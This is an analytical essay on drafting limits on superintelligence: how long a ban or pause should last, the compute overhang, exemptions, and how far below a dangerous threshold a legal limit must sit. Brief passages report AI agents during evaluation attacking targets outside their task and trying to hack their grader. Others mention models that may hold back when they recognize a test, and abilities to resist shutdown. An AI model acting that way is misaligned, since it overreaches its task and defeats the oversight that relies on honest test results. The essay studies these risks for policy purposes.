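A permanent ban contains no test that a developer could pass to end it, but a later legislature can repeal it or a court can strike it down. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, adds that a "Sputnik moment", in which a rival's progress alarms the government, could also lead to repeal. Few advocates want a ban to last forever. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favor building superintelligence after a very long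 delay.

| Design | Who decides that it ends | If nobody decides | Who must make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed term** | The legislature, in advance | Development resumes | Anyone who wants more time |
| **Renewable term** | A legislature or agency, at each deadline | It lapses under a sunset clause and continues under a review clause | Supporters under a sunset clause, developers under a review clause |
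| **Until conditions hold** | Whoever certifies the conditions | The restriction continues | Developers |
| **Permanent ban** | A later legislature or a court | The restriction continues | Anyone who wants to change the law |

How long a restriction lasts may depend little on its text. The nonprofit AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 under a deal called Plan A. According to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, the project rejected a complete and permanent pause partly because it expects one to collapse within a few years or decades. It also thinks secret projects become more likely the longer a pause lasts. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns instead that any pause could well become an indefinite ban in practice. Both could be right about different kinds of restriction, because a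 domestic law can stay in force simply because nobody repeals it, while a treaty between rivals needs each government to keep consenting.

### Conditions that may never hold

The 2025 superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. The comparison is a little unfair, since cellphones were not required to have a consensus in advance. But some researchers will always dissent, so the scientific condition could be very hard to meet. A commenter on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* was more hopeful, expecting people to want to resume AI development once they had real reason to trust the AIs.

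Supporters can also reply that the ban should never end if nobody can show that superintelligence would be safe, and that the conditions exist to ensure this. Mowshowitz takes roughly this view, arguing that developers should have to make a strong case that building superintelligence is wise, or at least "not insane".

The reply is a good one for the scientific condition, but public buy-in is a worse guide to danger, because voters might refuse it out of fear for their jobs or grant it before the safety work is done. Even Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. He would accept a risk low enough to be worth taking, given how much would be lost by not building it. This test is much easier to meet than the one the statement's wording suggests, and a statute would have to make clear which one it meant.

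Carlsmith objects to very high standards because waiting has its own risks. He puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent, and the average person's yearly chance of dying at 0.75 percent. If safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for some years, though maybe not for decades. His rule would end a halt when another year adds too little safety, even if the remaining risk is still uncomfortable.

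Bostrom makes a similar calculation but counts only the interests of people alive today, and finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. If safety research is making almost no progress, going ahead at once is generally best in his model, because waiting would do almost nothing to reduce the risk. If the initial risk is also extreme, it is best never to build superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks that leaving out future generations is a serious moral omission, and including them justifies longer delays. Neither calculation would work as a statutory test, because no regulator could measure a yearly fall in risk of 0.1 percentage points. But whoever certifies the conditions should at least have to consider what another year of delay would achieve.

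### What the time should produce

How long a restriction should last depends on what people do with the time. Carlsmith mainly wants it for alignment research, much of it done by AI systems because human researchers are scarce and slow. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use it to raise human intelligence until people are clever enough to solve alignment, and Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade. Governments could also use the time to prepare for advanced AI more generally, or to strengthen the restriction itself. Six months might be enough for companies to agree on a testing protocol, but it would be too short to enhance human intelligence. If a bill specifies a length but no purpose, nobody can judge whether the length is right.

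Even with a clear purpose, the length of a restriction is hard to set, because nobody has measured how productive safety research is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows how much this matters using a model based on the AI Futures Project's guesses. In the model, a limit on monthly risk delays development by 12 months under his central assumption, but the same limit delays it by 25 months if safety research is half as productive and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A legislature can fix either the end date or the acceptable danger, but it has to accept whatever results for the other.

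Carlsmith would have developers submit a safety case to a neutral third party to determine whether the time has served its purpose. A safety case is a detailed argument, with evidence, that the next system will be safe. Aviation and nuclear regulators already require something similar. He expects developers to do this at each new level of capability, rather than once at the end of a single long pause.

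There is a good practical reason to lift the restriction in stages. The 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* objected that a pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. Today's models are far stronger, but the problem is the same. Researchers can show that a method works on existing models, but a complete halt prevents them from testing whether it still works on the next one. If the law allowed one somewhat stronger model under supervision, evaluators could publish their predictions about it beforehand and then check them.

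### The overhang argument

Suppose a law stops developers from training models above a certain size. While the law holds, factories keep making chips, training methods keep improving, and companies keep collecting data from the users of existing products, but none of this produces a stronger frontier model. When the law ends, developers can use all of it at once, and capability may rise within months by an amount that would otherwise have taken years. This stored-up potential is called an overhang. Safety researchers and governments would then have less time to study each level of capability than if there had been no halt.

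The size of the jump depends heavily on how long the halt lasts. Suppose a law caps the largest training run at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the world's stock of AI compute keeps tripling every year, as it did in 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Suppose also that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, an estimate by Ho and colleagues that Carlsmith cites. Efficiency then improves 2.8-fold each year.

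In six months, the stock of chips and the efficiency of training methods each grow by a factor of 1.7, so a developer can train a model that would have taken 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods. In three years, the stock of chips grows by a factor of 27 and efficiency by a factor of 22.6. Together that is a factor of about 610, equivalent to a run of 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the old methods.

Growth might be slower. Epoch AI also reports that additions of new computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, especially if researchers have less compute for experiments.

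| Growth during the halt | Jump after six months | Jump after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips triple yearly; compute needed halves every 8 months | 2.9 times | 610 times |
| Chips grow 2.5 times yearly; compute needed halves every 16 months | 2.1 times | 74 times |
| No new chips; compute needed halves every 8 months | 1.7 times | 23 times |
| No new chips; compute needed halves every 16 months | 1.3 times | 4.8 times |

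So an overhang is a weak objection to a six-month pause and a serious one to a pause of several years.

These figures are based on the assumption that a developer can turn all the growth into one enormous training run. AI Impacts contrasts this with a model in which developers resume at the old rate, so a three-year halt delays everything by three years. It places the truth somewhere in between. Developers learn from each run how to do the next, and a halt also interrupts the revenue, recruitment and AI assistance that speed up research. History provides little evidence of large jumps. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* concludes that there are none. A commenter later found signs of an overhang in the size of the American navy between the world wars, and perhaps the Italian navy, but not in the navies of the other great powers.

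Unlike warships, however, AI models increasingly do the research that produces better ones. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research group broadly sympathetic to Plan A, considers what happens if compute keeps growing while the deal holds back software. By 2033 there would be about 100 times as much compute, and by 2040 about 100 times as much as in 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", meaning runaway recursive self-improvement, about five times faster. At that rate, if the deal broke down, the explosion would run about 25 times faster in 2033 and 600 times faster in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 or a day in 2040.

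Some pause advocates deny that stockpiled chips matter much. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* argues that taking humans out of AI research will speed up progress far more than any stockpile will. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the two effects multiply, because extra chips let automated researchers work faster.

Gan offers a better reason for doubt. He separates the danger of keeping a capable model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which builds up with each gain in capability. Developers who catch up quickly spend fewer months at each dangerous level. In his scenario, an early 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 percent, even if nobody learned anything about safety during it. But he assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a year or a week. The faster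 gain is probably more dangerous, because people need time to discover what a new model does.

The most direct remedy is to stop adding chips as well. In the example above, that reduces the three-year jump from 610 times to 23 times. Forethought leans toward banning new data centers and chip factories at first and letting software improve slowly, because governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones. The drawback is that large models with readable reasoning are probably easier to oversee than small, efficient ones that reason in a form humans can't follow. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the AI Futures Project's alternative, which is to let compute grow and destroy the new chips if the deal breaks down. Forethought rightly doubts that a government would destroy them, since the economic losses would be immediate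 and enormous.

AI Impacts suggests another remedy, a compute ceiling that rises gradually instead of disappearing. Because methods would improve during the halt, a drafter would have to start the ceiling well below its earlier level. In the faster-growth example, 10²⁶ FLOP after three years achieves what used to take 2.3 × 10²⁷, so the ceiling would have to reopen at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to restart at the old level of capability. A gradual restart also works only if the restriction ends on schedule, since a sudden repeal or a broken treaty would bring the whole jump in capability at once.

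Growing compute also makes a broken treaty more likely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. If it waited two years, growth in compute would cut that to 5.7 months, leaving the leader much less time to respond. In Gan's example, a voluntary agreement is sustainable for about 19 months, after which deterring a secret advance costs more than cooperation is worth. Plan A's full pause, from 2035 to 2040, would last more than three times as long, though Gan finds that cheaper monitoring or shared safety research would make an agreement sustainable for longer.

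### Restarting from a worse position

Even without a jump, the world might restart AI development under worse conditions than when it stopped. In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht argues that the current path is unusually lucky because developers have little unused compute, several private companies share the lead, and liberal democracies control most of the supply chain. He fears that a halt "resets the race" and that the next attempt would lack these advantages.

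*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* objects that Leicht treats a pause as drawing a new hand of cards, when the point is to buy time to improve the situation. Leicht conceded in response that he had not developed the idea well. He explained that the companies and investors behind today's AI would probably not survive a serious pause intact, and that some of their compute would go to other uses. But everyone would know that advanced AI is possible, so governments and other determined groups would look for new routes to it, perhaps ones that need fewer chips and are designed to escape notice.

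This is plausible for a long or open-ended halt, but much less so for a six-month one, provided investors believe it will end on time. It also conflicts somewhat with the overhang argument, because if a halt scares off investors, companies will buy fewer chips and less compute will accumulate. A pause could waste the present advantages or lead to a sudden jump in capabilities, but it is unlikely to do both to the full extent.

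The value of the advantages depends on where the current path leads. The reply to Leicht dismisses democratic control of the supply chain because its author expects the race to end in extinction whoever is ahead. Leicht does not think the world is heading for disaster by default, so in his view stopping would sacrifice much more.

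## Deciding what developers may still build

The drawbacks of a restriction depend on how long it lasts and which useful systems it keeps people from building. Supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence argue that it would sacrifice little. Most people want AI for better medicine, faster science and ordinary products such as coding assistants. Narrow systems built for one kind of task, or general models like today's, can provide those. Few of these uses need a machine that outperforms everyone at nearly everything, so a law can forbid that machine and still allow them. A pause on large training runs would also block the next general model, even if it were only a slightly better assistant.

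A ban and a pause both leave present models in use, and both hold back superintelligence. Only a ban allows developers to build the general models in between, so its advantage over a pause depends on how valuable those models are. Saying that present systems are good enough is therefore a weak reason to prefer a ban, because if they are, a pause also gives up little.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), which gives the most developed version of the argument, quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind. Webb thought that models of the GPT-4 generation could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" if developers refined them but built nothing larger. He was describing the world under a pause on larger models, so his remark supports a pause at least as well as a ban.

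### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, wants developers to build Tool AI, his term for systems that people can control and that help people instead of replacing them. He sorts AI by three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or consequential actions without much human oversight, as a self-driving car does. It has strong generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for, as GPT-4 does. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, as AlphaFold does at predicting protein shapes. A general system must match experts across a broad range of tasks to count as strongly intelligent.

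He thinks the worst dangers come from combining all three properties, which would let AI replace people wholesale. The extreme case is "full AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which performs essentially all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top human experts. He reserves "superintelligence" for anything beyond that, so his threshold is a little lower than the 2025 statement's. His rules become stricter as a system has more of these properties.

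| System | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk; possibly an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration with the government | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing that the risk is below a set limit, plus controls such as a permanent kill switch |
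| Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ operations per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

Only the last row is a prohibition, and it depends on how much compute a system uses. A developer could still get permission for a system with all three properties if the system stayed under the compute caps and the developer could prove enough about its safety. Aguirre hopes that liability would leave few developers willing to try. He would make developers of such systems pay for any harm the systems caused, regardless of fault, and expose executives to criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers could escape this stricter liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or provably safe, or that it used no more than a tenth of the compute the caps allow.

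His plan therefore combines a ban with a limit on training. Its first step is for the US government to ask companies to stop any new training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. No one had used that much when he wrote, so the request would have blocked the next generation of models without affecting existing ones. The plan offers little support to people who prefer a ban because it avoids limits on training.

Aguirre also concedes that his three properties are hard to separate. Raising one to a very high level tends to raise the others, and it may be hard to build a highly general and capable model that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests training models with deliberately weak planning, or "oracles" that avoid questions about how to act. But to count as passive, a model must be nearly unable to act alone "even under modest modification". Since developers routinely connect language models to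 software that lets them act, the strongest general models would probably fail that test.

### Gains close to the forbidden level

The claim that a ban preserves the benefits holds up well for narrow systems. Aguirre estimates that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. A narrow successor could use about five million times as much compute as AlphaFold and still be under his cap.

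The mathematical results of autumn 2026 came from the companies' strongest general models. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given it about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In December, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. A team of AI agents, guided by a mathematician, had produced it using an internal version of the company's Gemini 4 model.

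A model that receives a problem and returns a proof can be fairly passive, so Aguirre might only require its developer to register it before training. The DeepMind agents had more autonomy and would probably need approval. Either would be illegal if it exceeded his compute cap, however harmless it was. The 2025 statement, on its narrower reading, would have allowed both, while a pause that began in 2025 would have delayed them. The case for a ban over a pause depends on intermediate models being valuable, so these results are good evidence for it. But they also suggest that general models become more useful as they approach the forbidden level, in which case a ban would sacrifice more benefits than its supporters usually admit.

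Medicine may be similar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In earlier essays, as summarized in Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!*, he imagined "a country of geniuses in a data center" doing a century of science in a decade. Aguirre says medicine doesn't need "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses", because millions of human researchers could do the work with better tools. If Amodei is right about what fast cures require, the largest medical gains depend on systems that Aguirre would either forbid or allow only under very strict conditions. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer under his approach and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is justified because cures would be of little use after a war or social collapse brought on by AI.

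Companies will also leave a margin below any legal limit that carries a prison sentence. They are likely to leave a larger margin when the limit is vague, so a vaguely worded ban on superintelligence could block many of the same models as a pause.

### When the definition catches ordinary AI

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has drawn this objection. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written rules. The bill's one-page summary sets a much lower bar for superintelligence than the 2025 statement does, since a system could qualify by matching human performance across a broad range of tasks.

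Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) focuses on another part of the bill, a list of six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the list. By their own description, the bill would outlaw products already in use. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which gives developers another reason to avoid building anything close to the banned capabilities.

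Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes a broader objection. In ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), he argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He considers these benefits tangible and many of the worst risks speculative, so he wants safety work to continue alongside development. His objection is strong against the bill's pause and wide definitions, but much weaker against a ban limited to superintelligence, because models allowed under such a ban could provide most of the benefits he lists.

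Castro had already opposed a ban the year before in ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), which described today's systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats" that were already producing breakthroughs in medicine, materials science and climate research. A ban on superintelligence would not affect those systems, so their success is not a reason to oppose it. Instead of a ban, he recommended monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems. Like liability, these measures suit harms that people can repair, but a loss of control might be irreparable.

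The bill's sponsors would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or launching unauthorized cyberattacks, so a model might return to use afterward. This could work for behavior developers can train away. It is less convincing for automated AI research, which draws on the same programming and reasoning skills that make a model useful elsewhere. Casar has also proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, according to Reason. When asked how it would work, he pointed back to the existing bill, which never defines recursive self-improvement.

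Others accept that the law might have downsides but still think building superintelligence is a bad gamble. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill. He said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. These are reasons to prohibit superintelligence, but they do not justify defining it so broadly that the ban also covers coding assistants.

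### What a delay costs

Aguirre argues that waiting is much safer than rushing because "almost everyone" will still be able to enjoy the rewards later. Bostrom emphasizes the people who will die before then. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a successful superintelligence might have saved many of them.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, he gives the average living person another 40 years. With it, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which implies a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises average life expectancy when

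(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom also assumes in his model that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives. Elsewhere in the paper, he doubts that slightly weaker AI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach most of the world. A superintelligence might design much better treatments, but they would probably face some of the same delays. The daily death toll is therefore closer to an upper limit on the lives lost per day of waiting than to an estimate of them.

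Haggstrom shares Carlsmith's objection about future generations and adds that Bostrom leaves out most of what living people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took the risk. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he would not endorse its exclusive focus on existing people as his overall view, but thought its implications were worth working out.

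*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets a much lower limit on acceptable risk. It assumes that transformative AI would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year, discounts future benefits by 3 percent a year, and uses moderate risk aversion, so that extra consumption matters less as people get richer. On these assumptions, society should build the technology only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. If the risk continued and grew with consumption, society should never build it. Bostrom's 97 percent is about 350 times higher than the one-off limit, probably in large part because his model counts centuries of added life as a benefit, while the economic model mainly counts added consumption, which soon loses much of its value.

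Neither calculation favors a ban over a pause of the same length, because both delay superintelligence equally. A permanent ban would delay it longer, and the longer delay can outweigh the advantage of a narrower target. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) says that a temporary pause may be needed, perhaps for several years, but opposes the bill because a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far.

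Better medicine could make waiting for superintelligence much less deadly. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that treatments will cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence. Society could then wait 50 years for safer AI, with a lower risk of dying in the meantime than a ten-year wait would carry today. Anyone drafting a long ban therefore has a strong reason to exempt medical AI.

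### Choosing the exemptions

A drafter must decide whether to restrict training, deployment or both. Bostrom's more detailed models support restricting deployment, because he expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then wait some months or a few years before full deployment. Aguirre calls building a system first and judging its safety afterward "a dangerous road", because its owners will be under great pressure to use it and somebody may leak or steal it.

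For superintelligence, Aguirre has the better argument. Amodei describes an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets outside their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The agents were still under evaluation, so a rule limited to public release would not have prevented the incident. A deployment rule makes more sense for weaker systems, as in the middle rows of Aguirre's table, because it lets developers build and test models that may turn out to be harmless. It should still cover internal use, because a laboratory could use a powerful model to help build the next one.

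The law also has to deal with models that already exist. If it bans possession, as the Sanders and Casar bill does, it could criminalize people who have already downloaded a model. Exempting existing models would protect them, but a developer could then keep improving an old model instead of training a new one. Aguirre's accounting rules mostly close this gap by adding the compute used for later refinement to the model's original total. They also count the compute behind any AI-generated training data, though not experiments that people discard. These rules could also restrict ordinary products. Developers often use a large model to train a small, cheap one, and the small one's total would then include the large one's. A modest medical assistant could be illegal because the model used to train it was above the cap.

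Research exemptions are harder to write. Aguirre suggests forbidding deliberately deceptive systems and those designed to escape confinement. But a safety researcher may need to make a small model deceptive to find out whether a test can detect the deception. A workable exemption could allow this if the work is registered in advance, runs on an isolated system, and stays below a low compute limit. A general exemption for "research" would be too wide, since companies can describe nearly all training as research. Bostrom warns that exempting national security work could move AI development into the military, where there is less transparency and more emphasis on destructive uses.

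Narrow systems trained with very large amounts of compute need a separate clause. Aguirre's cap applies to any AI model, so it would forbid even a weather model that exceeded it. Few narrow systems today are trained with close to 10²⁷ FLOP, but the problem would grow if regulators lowered the cap to keep up with better training methods. A drafter could exempt systems that do only a fixed set of tasks and require developers to prove that modest changes wouldn't let them do others. A narrow system can still be dangerous, however. Aguirre would apply stricter rules to an expert virology system, even a narrow and passive one, because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

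## Racing to the threshold when only superintelligence is banned

A ban on superintelligence alone leaves weaker systems legal, including one that would become superintelligent after a few more weeks of training. Companies could therefore race to get as close to the limit as they dared, and officials might not learn that a company had crossed it until afterward.

Staying just below a legal limit is fairly safe if lawmakers set the limit well below the level at which disasters happen. Many drivers do this with speed limits, and many developers would do it with a compute cap. But a ban on superintelligence alone sets the limit at the level people fear.

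### Why developers would approach the limit

The company closest to the limit would probably have the best product. It would also have the least distance to cover if the ban ended or a rival broke it. The threat of prison should persuade many companies to leave a margin, but the company that leaves the smallest one will take customers from the others unless they move closer too. The threat is also weak because prosecutors would struggle to prove the offense in advance.

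Nobody knows exactly where the limit lies, so each developer must rely on its own estimate, and the most overconfident one will go furthest. Suppose five companies each have a 10 percent chance of badly overestimating how far they can safely go, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. With 20 companies it is 88 percent. Companies use similar tests, so their errors would be correlated, which makes it less likely that any company errs but more likely that several err together. The number of competitors may also grow. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) warns that better algorithms and chips could allow much smaller groups to build superintelligence, perhaps within a few years.

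Even a single company can have trouble telling whether it has crossed a threshold. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic added in a private version that the true factor might plausibly exceed 2. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

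METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. If the law had forbidden companies to double their pace, Anthropic could have chosen a defensible method that showed it was complying.

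### Why officials would find out late

METR concluded on November 5, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The outside finding came about 16 weeks after July 15, even though the company had cooperated and shared private data. Other experts cannot fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

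An uncooperative company could cause a longer delay. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates a company's models only if the company agrees, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank.

Tests can also measure capability only up to a point. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on METR's tasks, near the most METR could measure without writing new ones. Above the top of its range, a test cannot distinguish a slightly better model from a far better one, and regulators would most need that distinction near the banned threshold.

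A model may also recognize a test and hold back, and even an honest refusal can hide an ability. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. Two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, refused one of the eight tasks. The researchers treated the refusals as missing data, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but a regulator would need to know what the models could do if somebody got around the refusal.

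Finally, a model can become more capable after its last test without any new training. Developers can connect it to better tools, let many copies work together, or give it more time. Jaffe and Sherburn had an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. This made it about 1.38 times as efficient, equal to 1.4 months of normal progress between models, and raised total costs by 53 percent. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero. But a run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run with a human expert, so developers could spend much more on each model run and still spend less than they would on an expert.

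### Calculating the safety margin

Because of these delays, the law has to stop development some distance below the dangerous level. The size of this safety margin depends on how fast the relevant ability grows and how long officials take to act.

If an ability doubles every *d* months, and officials need *t* months to detect a violation and stop it, the ability grows in the meantime by a factor of

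2^(*t*/*d*)

If an AI ability doubles every three months, and detecting and stopping a violation takes six months, the ability will quadruple before anyone can intervene. To keep it below the dangerous level, lawmakers would have to set the legal limit at a quarter of that level.

The six months are an assumption, though a modest one if METR's finding alone took almost four. The three months come from TasteVal, which measures how efficiently a model chooses experiments, not its general intelligence. The model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, runs the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt the same tasks and used the best attempt on each as the standard. A model scores 2 if it matches that result in half the computing time. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3. Among leading models, the score has doubled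 about every 3.0 months since December 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

The table gives the legal limit as a share of the dangerous level.

| The ability doubles every | Officials need 3 months | Officials need 6 months | Officials need 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | 29% | 9% | Under 1% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
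| 5 months | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 14 months | 86% | 74% | 55% |

The limit depends as much on the choice of measure as on the delay. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared how good each model's final result was, regardless of the computing time it used. That score has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, and would put the six-month limit at about 75 percent instead of 25. The faster measure, which counts computing time, is more relevant for a drafter worried about runaway AI research, because halving the computing time per result helps a researcher as much as doubling the speed of the hardware. Anthropic reports a similar pace for the length of task that models can reliably complete, which has been doubling about every four months and would put the limit at 35 percent.

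TasteVal probably doesn't capture all of research ability. It doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, as real research often does, efficiency fell by roughly half. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a genuinely new component. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, is more skeptical. Kanke had six frontier models propose 415 experiments based on recent papers and rank them. The experiments they ranked first were better than random picks, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the first experiment each model had written down.

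Most of these doubts are about how good the models are, but the margin depends on how fast they improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models, both lost about the same proportion of their efficiency, so the result gives no reason to expect slower growth. The lack of new ideas is a better reason to expect slower growth, because progress may slow once tuning and recombining known methods stops working.

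Progress could also speed up. Doubling the pace would square the growth during the delay, so a fourfold margin would have to become sixteenfold. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Halving the delay would offset a doubled pace, and speed limits on recursive self-improvement would also help. If neither is possible, the limit may have to be set below the level of existing models, which is one argument for halting frontier training.

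### Restricting precursor capabilities

A law can't set its limit at a fraction of superintelligence, because no test measures superintelligence as a single quantity. The standard remedy is to restrict precursor capabilities, which are abilities that suggest superintelligence is near or would help somebody build it. Each is easier to recognize than superintelligence and should appear earlier.

ControlAI, a nonprofit run by Miotti that campaigns for a ban, gives automated AI research and hacking as examples in *The Direct Institutional Plan*. It has since written a much more detailed list for Britain. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's draft in Parliament as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

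ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the threat it poses, not by comparison with human thinking. A system qualifies if it could seriously damage British security because it can neutralize or get around the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The bill then deals with three kinds of precursor:

- **Resources**, initially compute. Major suppliers would have to record who uses it and how much.
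- **Skills**, initially hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against any "material improvement" in these skills.
- **Accelerants**, initially automated AI research, which the bill would ban outright. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

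The rule on skills restricts improvement rather than setting a fixed level, so companies have no threshold to race toward. An improvement is material if a relevant expert would see "a meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity". This test works for an update to an existing model, but a model trained from scratch has no earlier capacity to compare against. A drafter could fix this by naming a baseline, such as the best model available when the law took effect.

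Hacking is probably the easiest skill to test, because evaluators can let a model attack an isolated network and see whether it gets in. Current models can already hack. Miotti writes that Anthropic withheld Mythos from wide release in April 2026 because of its cyberattack capabilities, and quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that OpenAI can no longer rule out that one of its models has "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its framework.

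The other skills are harder to test. Evaluators can give a model a small budget and see whether it makes money, but they can't ethically check whether it could talk volunteers into seriously harming themselves. They can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons without letting it make one.

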